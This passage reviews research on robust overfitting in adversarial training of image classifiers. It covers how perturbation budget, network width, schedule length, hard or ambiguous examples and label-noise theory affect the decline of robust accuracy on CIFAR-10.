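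The decline should fade as the perturbation budget shrinks, because robust accuracy at a budget of zero is by definition clean accuracy, which rarely falls late in standard training. In the experiment, the decline is already faint at 2/255.

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) found a similar dependence on the perturbation budget, with no decline at a budget of zero. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-5 on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs, using Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001. Because the learning rate was constant, the budget's effect can't come only from the rate cuts in the usual schedule. Dong and colleagues attribute the effect to perturbations that make some labels wrong, and a later section examines their theorem.

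Above 8/255 the trend seems to reverse. The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results for the same network at larger training budgets.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 (%) | Best (%) | Final (%) | Drop (points) | Drop as a share of the best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 12/255 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12 |
| 16/255 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10 |

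The drop shrinks from 5.3 to 3.2 points as the budget grows, but peak robust accuracy also falls, so the network loses about a tenth of its robust accuracy at all three budgets. Wei and colleagues do not state the test budget. The steep fall in peak accuracy suggests that each network was tested at its own training budget, which would make the test harder at larger budgets. The table is therefore weak evidence that very large budgets protect against robust overfitting.

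Wei and colleagues explain both trends with their measure of reliance on features that several classes share. Between the best and final checkpoints, this score fell by 16.6 at a budget of 8/255 but by only 9.1 at 16/255. They argue a network trained at a very large budget learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. At 2/255, they found no significant difference between the two checkpoints.

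They support this with a small mathematical model. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature shared with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the classes' own features and w₂ to the shared ones, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Minimizing the loss under an attack of size ε gives

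$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

The extra term σ/√π arises because the correct class's score has to exceed the higher of two noisy rival scores. This term makes w₂ reach zero before w₁ as ε grows. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, for example, the classifier stops using the shared features when ε is about 0.36 but keeps using the others until ε reaches 0.5. Wei and colleagues also prove that raising w₂ from zero towards w₁ makes the correct class more likely to score highest under attack, so minimizing this loss can discard useful features.

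The model makes it plausible that training at a larger perturbation budget discards shared features. But it describes only the weights that minimize the loss, so it cannot show accuracy peaking early in training and then falling. Wei and colleagues use the same theorem to explain why the decline grows up to 8/255 and shrinks beyond that. The theorem does not predict where the trend reverses, so their argument rests mostly on measurements of real networks.

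### Network size

In 2020, Rice and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer Wide ResNet while keeping the data, attack and schedule fixed. The largest network their hardware could run had a width factor of 20, twice the usual value, which gave it roughly four times as many weights.

The table compares this network with their standard one and includes four networks from Dong and colleagues, who trained for 160 epochs with learning rate cuts at epochs 80 and 120 and tested with AutoAttack. All six results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

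| Network | Test attack | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 10-step PGD | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| Wide ResNet 28-20 | 10-step PGD | 58.2 | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| VGG-19 | AutoAttack | 42.21 | 39.12 | 3.09 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 |
| Wide ResNet 28-5 | AutoAttack | 49.85 | 42.89 | 6.96 |
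| Wide ResNet 34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.29 | 46.04 | 6.25 |

Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 raised the best accuracy by 1.4 points and the final accuracy by 2.6, so the drop narrowed but remained large. The AutoAttack results for the two Wide ResNets show the same pattern, although those networks differ in depth as well as width. Extra width is a poor substitute for early stopping. After full training, the network with width factor 20 was 5.6 points less robust than the network with width factor 10 was at its best checkpoint.

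VGG-19, an older design without the shortcut connections of a residual network, had the smallest drop in robustness but also the lowest peak, so a small drop does not indicate a good network. Its clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points between the two checkpoints, far more than any other network's in the table, so it was still learning a lot about unperturbed images when its robustness peaked.

Rice and colleagues also looked for double descent over model size, a pattern in which test error falls as networks get larger, then rises, then falls again. In standard training, the second fall usually starts around the size at which a network can just fit its whole training set.

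Their fully trained networks followed this pattern, and robust accuracy kept improving beyond a width factor of 5. At that width, the networks were still far from fitting all their perturbed training images, so the turning point came earlier than the standard account would suggest. Rice and colleagues say that accuracy at the best checkpoint still improves with width. If the dip mainly affects the final networks, robust overfitting during training probably causes at least part of it.

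They conclude that long training reduces robustness whatever the size of the network. Dong and colleagues found an exception in a small network, whose robust test accuracy never declined. Their experiments included width factors below 1, which give networks narrower than the basic design. A network that small may be unable to fit the perturbed training images closely enough to overfit them. (Whether small networks can be robust at all is a separate question, for a later section on capacity.)

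### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Wei and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each patch contributes. DeiT-Ti's final checkpoint relied less on shared features than its best one, as in ResNet-18. That suggests a similar process, but this comparison does not measure how much robustness the transformer lost.

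Theoretical work gives a reason why overfitting might do little harm in some transformers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial data with two classes. One patch of each input carries the class signal, a vector of length ‖μ‖, and the others contain only random noise. If the model is large enough and the signal strong enough, training can bring the robust training loss close to zero while robust test accuracy stays at or above

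$$1-\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

Here d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the budget per patch and C is a constant. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. Raising τ from zero to half the signal's length cuts the exponent to a quarter of its original value, which could lower a guaranteed accuracy of 99.97% to about 86%.

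Zhang and colleagues identify three ranges of perturbation size. With small perturbations, training resembles clean training, and attention learns to pick out the signal. Moderate perturbations cancel almost all learning in the attention mechanism, so it weights the patches nearly equally and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still generalize but needs a stronger signal or more training examples. With large perturbations, test error is substantial.

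This agrees with the experiments in that larger perturbation budgets make robust generalization harder. But the guarantee applies only to the network at the end of training, so it does not show whether an earlier checkpoint was more robust. It also requires signal and noise patches to be cleanly separated, which they are not in real photographs.

### Training length

Rice and colleagues found that training longer reduced robustness in runs of ordinary length. One of their schedules raised the learning rate steadily to 0.2 and then lowered it to zero. Extending it from 200 to 300 epochs lowered both the best and the final robust accuracy of a pre-activation ResNet-18. Another schedule lowered the rate in ten small steps over 500 epochs, and robust accuracy still declined after its peak.

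They argued from these results and the width experiment that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Widening the network and training longer both allow it to fit more complicated functions. If only that complexity mattered, the two changes should have similar effects. But beyond a certain width, widening the network improved robustness, while training longer reduced it at every width they tried.

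Dong and colleagues disagreed in 2021, arguing that earlier runs had been too short. They pointed to double descent over epochs, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. In standard training, this often requires a training set with many wrong labels. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) reproduced the pattern in standard training and suggested that it comes from fitting noise. Its method starts updating the training targets after 40 epochs, and test error fell steadily from that point on. Dong and colleagues reasoned that if adversarial perturbations also make labels wrong, adversarial training should show the same double descent.

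To test this, they trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD at 8/255. The learning rate stayed at 0.1 throughout, with no weight decay. The results depended on the size of the network:

- In a large network, with a width factor of 5, robust test accuracy peaked and declined, then began to rise again after about 1,000 epochs.
- In a medium-sized network, it peaked and declined without recovering.
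- In a small network, it kept improving.

Dong and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent. Their "large" network was only half as wide as the standard Wide ResNet in Rice and colleagues' experiments. They also saw a second improvement in a pre-activation ResNet-18 and in VGG-11, where it came later.

The two groups' observations are compatible because they trained so differently. The runs can be roughly compared by adding up the learning rate over all epochs, which indicates how much total movement the schedule allows. The standard 200-epoch recipe gives 100 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.001, or about 10.6. Only 0.55 of that comes after the first learning-rate cut, equivalent to five or six epochs at the original rate. The table applies the same sum to other schedules. For these runs, Rice and colleagues used a ResNet-18, and Dong and colleagues used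 a Wide ResNet 28-5.

| Run | Schedule | Epochs | Sum of learning rates | Second rise in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Two tenfold cuts | 200 | 10.6 | None reported |
| Rice and colleagues | Ten small steps | 500 | 27.5 | None reported |
| Dong and colleagues | Two tenfold cuts | 1,000 | 14.5 | Not seen |
| Dong and colleagues | Gradual cosine decay | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |
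| Dong and colleagues | Rise to 0.2, then fall to zero | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Constant 0.1 | 1,000 or more | At least 100 | Yes |

A second rise appears only in the runs with the largest sums. This fits Dong and colleagues' suggestion that very small learning rates late in training delay the second rise. The sum is a crude measure because how far the weights move also depends on the gradients, and the two groups used different networks and weight decay. Still, it suggests that Rice and colleagues' runs could not have shown a second rise, even if longer runs would have.

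The run with a constant learning rate is the best evidence for Dong and colleagues' view, because a changing rate can produce a second improvement by itself. In Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch run, robust accuracy improved once while the rate rose and again while it fell. The changing rate may also explain the second improvement in Dong and colleagues' longer run, which used the same shape of schedule.

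The decline at a constant learning rate may not be the same one that follows a learning rate cut. In the standard CIFAR-10 recipe, robust test accuracy begins its lasting decline only after the first cut, but Dong and colleagues saw a decline without any cut. This may have happened because they didn't use weight decay, since Pang and colleagues found that networks with less weight decay start overfitting sooner. A long constant-rate run with the usual weight decay would help separate the effects of weight decay and the learning rate cut.

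Dong and colleagues do not claim that the second rise regains the first peak. Even if it did, that peak would probably be low. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 53.3% when the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, but only 50.7% when it fell to 0.05, so a run with no cut would probably peak lower still. Waiting for the recovery also takes a lot of computation. On the full training set, 1,000 epochs take five times as much as the standard recipe and about ten times as much as stopping shortly after epoch 100.

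## Do hard or mislabeled training examples cause it?

Hard training examples probably cause much of the decline, because the network starts to fit many of them only late in training. Most of them seem to be ambiguous images rather than mislabeled ones. In Wu, Xia and Wang's ResNet-18 run, the network learned roughly a quarter of its perturbed training images only after the decline had begun. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups investigated whether such examples cause the decline, but their answers seem to contradict each other, since some blame high-loss examples and others blame low-loss ones.

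### Memorized, hard and low-quality examples

A network memorizes an example when it classifies that example correctly only because the example was in its training set. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues measured this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) using self-influence, which is the chance that a network classifies an example correctly after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. A typical photograph of a dog has a self-influence near zero, because the network can learn to recognize it from the other dog photographs. A dog labeled "cat" has a high self-influence, because little else in the data supports that label. A correctly labeled photograph of a very unusual kind of dog also has a high self-influence, but memorizing it can help if a similar dog appears in the test set.

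Measuring self-influence takes many training runs, so most studies of robust overfitting use the loss on an example instead. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and 2.3 when it is 10%. A high loss means the example is hard for the network at that moment, but it may have a low loss fifty epochs later.

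Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, used the whole run. Their score, learning stability, is the share of epochs in which the network classifies an example correctly under attack:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\Big|\{\,t : f_t(x+\delta)=y\,\}\Big|$$

T is the number of epochs, and f_t is the network at epoch t. An image that the network gets right in 40 of 160 epochs scores 0.25. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times with 10-step PGD and averaged each image's rank over the ten runs. The scores varied with training length, but the ranking stayed similar across random starts, network types and training methods.

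The lowest-ranked images often look ambiguous to people too. Chengyu Dong and colleagues call them low-quality examples, but the term applies only to adversarial training. In standard training, the low-quality half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the high-quality half.

### Removing low-quality examples

Both halves had the same number of images from each class. PGD training on the high-quality half produced high robust accuracy with almost no decline, in sharp contrast to training on the low-quality half.

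Chengyu Dong and colleagues then removed examples gradually, lowest quality first, and compared the results with those from removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-10, the decline vanished once they had removed about 30% of the images for PGD training, or about 50% for TRADES. After random removal, a clear decline usually remained. It is surprising that a smaller training set could prevent robust overfitting, because ordinary overfitting gets worse with less data.

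PGD training without the lowest-quality 40% of CIFAR-10 still came within about one point of its usual best robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The decline therefore did not disappear merely because the network had less robustness to lose.

They suggest that attacks on ambiguous images cause robust overfitting. An attack on a vague picture of a ship may add convincing features of an airplane, and training then forces the network to label those features as a ship. To test this, they took the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained network and trained it for 30 more epochs with an attack that pushed images towards "airplane" (and airplanes towards "truck"). Robust accuracy on airplanes was significantly lower than when the attack aimed at another class, while the remaining classes were about equally robust either way. The difference was small when the extra training used only high-quality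 images. Such an attack is artificial, but the result shows how fitting ambiguous images could destroy robustness the network already had.

### Does removing examples change the task?

Removing hard examples has at least three effects: the training set is smaller, the network gets fewer weight updates in the same number of epochs, and the remaining images are easier. Removing random examples also has the first two effects, so comparing the two isolates the third.

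That third effect does change the task, because the network trains on easier images than those in the test set, and this lowers clean accuracy. The table gives results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using AutoAttack and each run's best checkpoint.

| Training method | Low-quality images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 83.92 | 48.12 |
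| PGD | 20% | 82.26 | 48.24 |
| TRADES | None | 81.73 | 48.18 |
| TRADES | 20% | 78.16 | 49.35 |

Removing these examples from PGD training yields a negligible gain in robust accuracy, equal to 12 of the 10,000 test images. With TRADES, removal raises robust accuracy by 1.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points. The gains are also smaller for larger networks, and in a test with a larger training perturbation budget of 12/255, removal made a Wide ResNet 34-10 less robust. Chengyu Dong and colleagues advise against using removal as a defence.

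The experiments are good evidence that the decline depends on hard examples in the training set, but they do not show that those examples are mislabeled.

### How much damage can wrong labels do?

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabeled images in the training sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the latter a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They also proved that fitting such errors can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

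A simple case of their theorem has data in k separate clusters of equal probability. Each cluster has radius ρ and contains only one class. Each training label is wrong with probability η. With at least

$$m=\frac{k}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

training examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every cluster contains a mislabeled example. Any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart. If a classifier fits all the training labels, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can therefore move any input onto a mislabeled example and get the wrong answer. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable, even if the classifier gets nearly all clean inputs right.

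Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with standard training support this. They gave random labels to part of MNIST and trained a convolutional network on the whole dataset. As the share of random labels grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply while clean test error rose much more slowly. In a simpler two-class task, the network fitted the correct labels first and was much less vulnerable at that stage than after it had fitted the wrong ones. They suggest that this is one reason early stopping helps robustness.

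Adversarial training avoids fitting some wrong labels. When 15% of MNIST training images had random labels, a standard network fitted the whole training set, but an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. About 9,000 images had random labels, and roughly 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong, since one in ten is correct by chance. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

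Adversarial training also failed to fit some correctly labeled but rare images. On CIFAR-10, the training images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher self-influence than average. Sanyal and colleagues think the failure to fit rare images partly explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

Real label errors are too rare to be the main cause of robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Chengyu Dong and colleagues had to remove about 15,000 images to end the decline in robust accuracy under PGD training, but only a very small share of the dataset is mislabeled. After inspecting low-quality images, they concluded that wrong labels were not the whole problem.

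### Can a network memorize random labels under attack?

Networks trained the standard way can memorize a training set whose labels are completely random. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021; conference version 2022), Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues asked whether adversarially trained networks can too. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and without the usual regularization.

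With the true labels, both PGD training and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, TRADES still reached 99.55%, but PGD training failed to learn. The TRADES result shows that the network has enough capacity to memorize random labels under attack, so PGD training must have failed because of how it searches for the weights. The TRADES network's robust test accuracy was only 0.15%, because random labels contain no useful information about new images.

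Yinpeng Dong and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, which lets the network memorize those first and their perturbed versions later. PGD training has only the adversarial loss J. They proved that if moving an input by a distance d changes the gradient of the clean loss L by at most Kd, then for any two sets of weights

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

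The extra term 2εK does not shrink as the two sets of weights get closer, so even a tiny weight update may change the gradient a lot. This is only an upper limit, but such abrupt changes also appeared in experiments. The best evidence comes from a direct test, in which PGD training could fit the random labels when it started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial loss. Larger networks did not help it fit them.

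### The one-hot label hypothesis

Random labels are an extreme case, but Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that memorization also causes robust overfitting when the labels are correct. They blame one-hot labels, which train the network to give 100% probability to one class. That target may be too confident for a perturbed image that lies close to another class, even if the original image's label is correct.

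Their first piece of evidence is that robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels should be more suitable. The second is that different networks find the same examples hard. Two networks of the same design ranked the training examples by adversarial loss with a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so they ordered about 92% of pairs the same way. Neither observation proves the hypothesis. Other explanations also predict less overfitting at small budgets, and agreement between networks shows only that hardness is largely a property of the data.

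Their regularizer is a stronger test, because it discourages overconfidence without removing any examples. Based on an existing method called temporal ensembling, it keeps a running average p of the network's predictions for each clean training image, updated once per epoch:

$$p\leftarrow 0.9\,p+0.1\,f(x), \qquad \text{loss}=L\big(f(x'),y\big)+w\,\|f(x')-\hat p\|^2$$

Here x′ is the perturbed image and p̂ is p rescaled so its probabilities sum to one. The weight w rises gradually to 30. Suppose the average assigns a probability of 40% to the correct class of a hard image. If the network jumped to 95% on the perturbed image, the ordinary loss would fall by about 0.9, but at full weight the penalty for that class alone would be about 9. The network can therefore become more confident only slowly.

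The next table shows the results for ResNet-18 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Training method | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47.85 | 41.62 | 6.23 | 83.76 → 84.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with regularizer | 50.37 | 49.36 | 1.01 | 82.36 → 82.69 |
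| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.86 | 46.73 | 2.13 | 81.34 → 82.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with regularizer | 49.40 | 48.77 | 0.63 | 83.66 → 83.89 |
| SVHN | PGD | 46.61 | 38.24 | 8.37 | 89.00 → 90.55 |
| SVHN | PGD with regularizer | 51.44 | 50.61 | 0.83 | 90.09 → 90.91 |

The regularizer removes most of the decline and also raises the peak, which early stopping can't do. On CIFAR-10, the final checkpoint with the regularizer is 1.5 points more robust than the best checkpoint from plain PGD training. The regularizer is less effective at preventing the decline on larger networks. On a Wide ResNet 34-10 trained with it, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD still fell from 59.30% to 56.63%.

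These results support the hypothesis but do not prove it, because the penalty also pulls predictions on perturbed images towards those on clean images, much as TRADES does. This pull cannot explain the whole benefit, since the penalty also improved TRADES. Softened labels and self-distillation, which also reduce confidence, have a similar effect.

### The case against low-loss examples

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) disagreed with Yinpeng Dong's group, whom they read as blaming high-loss examples. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, leaving out examples with adversarial losses in chosen ranges. The decline in robust test accuracy ended when they left out low-loss examples from the start of training, but not when they left out high-loss examples starting around epoch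 100.

Yu and colleagues then split the low-loss examples into those whose loss was already low before the learning rate cut at epoch 100 and those whose loss became low only afterwards. The decline came mainly from the second group. They suggest that the attack becomes too weak on these images as the network grows more robust, so training on them does more harm than good. They propose keeping all the examples but raising the loss on any whose loss falls below a threshold, either by rescaling the loss or by shifting the weights.

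Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, found a similar pattern in standard training. When they removed the examples that the network had become confident about only after the first learning rate cut, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 4.84 to 4.42 points. Removing examples it was already confident about before the cut widened the gap to 5.57. These changes are small, but Lin and colleagues argue that the same sudden confidence, which they call over-memorization, also underlies robust and catastrophic overfitting.

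Their remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM), looks for examples with a low loss on the clean image. This also works for adversarial training, because about 90% of the images with the lowest clean loss are also among those with the lowest adversarial loss. After epoch 100, one version of DOM skips these examples, and the other transforms them repeatedly, for instance with RandAugment's random image changes, until their loss rises or the maximum number of attempts is reached. The table shows results for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

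| Training method | 20-step PGD, best → final (%) | AutoAttack, best → final (%) | AutoAttack drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.33 → 45.16 | 48.02 → 42.70 | 5.32 |
| PGD, DOM by removal | 55.48 → 52.52 | 42.87 → 32.90 | 9.97 |
| PGD with RandAugment | 52.73 → 47.84 | 48.39 → 44.27 | 4.12 |
| PGD, DOM with RandAugment | 52.83 → 50.39 | 48.41 → 46.62 | 1.79 |

Removal appears to work under PGD but almost doubles the decline under AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may discard useful information. The threshold may also contribute. They skipped any image with a clean loss below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability above about 22% for the correct class. Most of the training set probably met that condition when the filter switched on, so the network would have trained mainly on the images with the highest loss.

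Chengyu Dong and colleagues had already found that emphasizing hard examples can make PGD results misleading. GAIRAT, a method they say emphasizes such examples, reached 59.51% accuracy under 10-step PGD but only 32.34% under AutoAttack.

The transforming version of DOM works better, cutting the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.12 to 1.79 points, but its final checkpoint is still less robust than the best checkpoint of plain PGD training.

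### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring loss at different times. The low-loss examples that Yu and colleagues found harmful had a higher loss before the learning rate cut, so they were fairly hard examples that the network had since learned to fit. Many probably also count as low quality by Chengyu Dong's measure. His runs lasted 160 epochs with the first cut at epoch 80, so an image that the network classified correctly only after the cut could not score above 0.5.

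These studies also removed images in different ways. Chengyu Dong and colleagues deleted them before training began. Yu and colleagues ignored an image only while its loss was in the chosen range. For low-loss images, this works like early stopping applied to each image separately, and it keeps the network from becoming too confident about a hard image it has already fitted.

Experiments conflict on whether high-loss examples cause robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues still saw the decline after removing them, but Yinpeng Dong and colleagues reduced it with Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other. On ResNet-18, the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 5.90 to 1.11 points. The two experiments may have excluded different images. For example, an image with a middling loss at epoch 100 could pass Yu and colleagues' filter and still be memorized later.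 Tracking both loss and learning stability for the same images would show how much the groups overlap.

The remedies from the two sides also seem to have much the same effect. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, adding Yinpeng Dong's regularizer to the weight-shifting remedy of Yu and colleagues did not further improve robust accuracy. After 200 epochs with the weight-shifting remedy alone, the network gave the correct class of its training images an average probability of only about 40%. Adding a loss on clean images to either remedy made the network more confident about its training images and raised clean accuracy, but lowered robust accuracy.

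## Do adversarial perturbations make correct labels wrong?

Adversarial perturbations may leave some training labels more certain than the images justify, but the evidence that this causes robust overfitting is indirect. Annotation errors are too rare in CIFAR-10 to explain robust overfitting. Chengyu Dong and colleagues therefore argued in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) that adversarial training creates label noise even in a perfectly labeled dataset. An attack can make a picture of a cat look slightly more like a dog, but the network is still trained to call it a cat with complete certainty. In the same year, another group showed that robust overfitting also occurs in a simple model where every label is correct.

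### How noise enters a clean dataset

Dong and colleagues treat an image's true label as a probability distribution over the classes. For example, a blurry photograph might be 90% cat and 10% dog. A dataset stores only one class for each image, called the assigned label. The researchers assume that annotators make no errors when labeling the original images.

The attack then lowers the probability of the assigned class. In the example, the perturbed photograph might be 70% cat and 30% dog. Training still uses the original image's label, so the assigned labels no longer follow the true label distribution of the perturbed images.

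Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, measures this mismatch. For the photograph, it is 0.2. Dong and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels in the perturbed training set is at least the average of this distance over all images, minus an allowance for sampling error.

Their main theorem, Theorem 4.3, puts a lower limit on the noise. It assumes an attacker who knows the true probabilities and takes a single gradient step of size ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

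$$p_e(\mathcal{D}')\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big(1-q(\mathcal{D})\big)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

- p_e(𝒟′) is the share of wrong labels in the perturbed training set 𝒟′.
- q(𝒟) is the quality of the original data, meaning the average true probability of the assigned labels.
- L limits how fast the probability of the assigned class can change as the image changes.
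- σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability near the image.
- N is the number of training images, and δ here is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The first term is a lower limit on how far the attack can reduce the probability, based on the probability's slope at the original image. The slope is zero at an image whose label is certain and steeper at an ambiguous one, so this term depends on data quality. The second term accounts for the slope flattening as the attack proceeds. The third is the sampling error, about 0.6 percentage points for 50,000 images and δ = 0.05.

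Suppose L, σ_m and σ_M all equal 1 and the data quality is 0.8. Ignoring sampling error, the theorem's lower bound on the share of wrong labels is 0.75% at ε = 0.1, 1% at ε = 0.2 and zero at ε = 0.4. If the data quality rises to 0.9, the bound at ε = 0.1 falls to 0.25%.

Dong and colleagues describe the noise as proportional to the budget, but the guarantee is proportional only while the budget is small. They use this result to explain why robust overfitting fades at small budgets and on high-quality data, as it did in the experiments described earlier.

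### What does 10% label noise mean here?

Dong and colleagues use a set of identical images, whose class is certain, to show how slight changes to every image can add up to a lot of label noise. An attack lowers the probability of that class to 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining classes. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, so about 10% of the labels are wrong. If labels for 1,000 copies were drawn from the new distribution, about 900 would be the original class and about 100 would be some other class, but in the training set all 1,000 are the original class.

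The 10% in this example is an assumption. It does not follow from Theorem 4.3, because images whose labels are certain have a data quality of 1, which makes the first term zero.

These labels overstate how certain the class is, but the assigned class is still the most likely one for every perturbed copy. A classifier that always chose it would be as accurate as possible, and its only flaw would be overconfidence. Ordinary label noise does more direct harm because it gives similar images contradictory labels. Perturbations would have that effect only if they made images from different classes look alike, for instance by turning some cats and some dogs into similar in-between animals.

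### Do the assumptions hold for photographs?

The theorem's weakest assumption is that σ_m is above zero, which requires the probability of the assigned class to curve in every direction. Many changes to a photograph, such as a slightly different shade of background, should hardly affect how likely it is to show a cat. If σ_m is close to zero, the first term is too, and the theorem does not guarantee any label noise. The proof also relies on this curvature all the way to the nearest image whose label is certain, which may lie far outside the perturbation budget. For ℓ∞ attacks, the proof multiplies the second term by at least the square root of the number of pixel values, about 55 for CIFAR-10, but the theorem omits this factor.

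Real attacks are computed from the network being trained, not from the true label probabilities. Dong and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by proving that an adversarially trained classifier approximates the true probabilities. Their proof averages the labels of training images that lie close together, so it needs many images in each group. Photographs are rarely close enough to form such groups. If every CIFAR-10 training image were in its own group, the sampling term would exceed 8 at δ = 0.05, while the share of wrong labels cannot exceed 1. Larger groups would shrink this term but increase another error term. The extended theorem therefore almost certainly provides no guarantee for CIFAR-10.

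A slightly changed image also may not have a new true label at all. Researchers choose small perturbation budgets so that people will not notice the change, and if people would label the perturbed image the same way as the original, there is no mismatch. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, cite a measurement that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Two perturbations of 8/255 can close only about 0.063 of that distance, so no perturbed cat image can be identical to a perturbed dog image, and a sufficiently flexible network could fit every label without contradiction.

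Even with this separation, a perturbation could slightly shift the label probabilities, since an image can become more ambiguous without matching any photograph of another class. Asking people to label perturbed images would measure this shift directly.

### Two controls

Dong and colleagues looked for the effect in ordinary training, using 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images and a Wide ResNet 28-5. They perturbed the images once, by running PGD against a separate, adversarially trained ResNet-18, and kept the original labels. They then trained the Wide ResNet on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs. It clearly overfitted when the perturbation budget was 16/255, but not when it was trained on the unperturbed images.

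The other control replaced the attack with random Gaussian noise, which should not push an image towards any particular class. Dong and colleagues raised the noise to 80/255 to make the test error comparable to that in the adversarial case. The network still did not overfit, so large input changes alone are not enough to cause overfitting.

The controls show that robust overfitting can occur without an attack that adapts to the network during training. They are weaker evidence that the perturbations change the true labels. Adversarial perturbations contain patterns related to the classes, and a network could learn to rely on those patterns even if the images looked the same to people. Gaussian noise contains no such patterns, so comparing the two does not distinguish between these explanations. The overfitting was also prominent only at relatively large perturbation budgets, and 16/255 is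 twice the usual budget.

### Recalibrating the labels

If inherited labels are too certain, softer labels should reduce robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues take them from a network of the same design that they have already trained with PGD. For a perturbed image x′, the new label is

$$\lambda\, f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}_y$$

Here 𝟏_y is the original one-hot label, and f(x′; T) is the first network's prediction. The temperature T divides the network's scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes the prediction less confident. The weight λ sets how much the prediction counts.

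On CIFAR-10, the method selected T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the first network assigns a perturbed cat image probabilities of 90% cat and 10% dog, the new label is about 85% cat and 15% dog. If the network misclassifies the image, with 40% cat and 60% dog, the new label is about 55% cat and 45% dog. Mixing in the original label corrects some of the first network's mistakes.

The method picks T and λ by minimizing the average loss on perturbed validation images. If it mixed in those images' own labels, λ = 0 would give a perfect score, so Dong and colleagues instead use the predictions of an overfitted network, usually the final checkpoint of the first training run.

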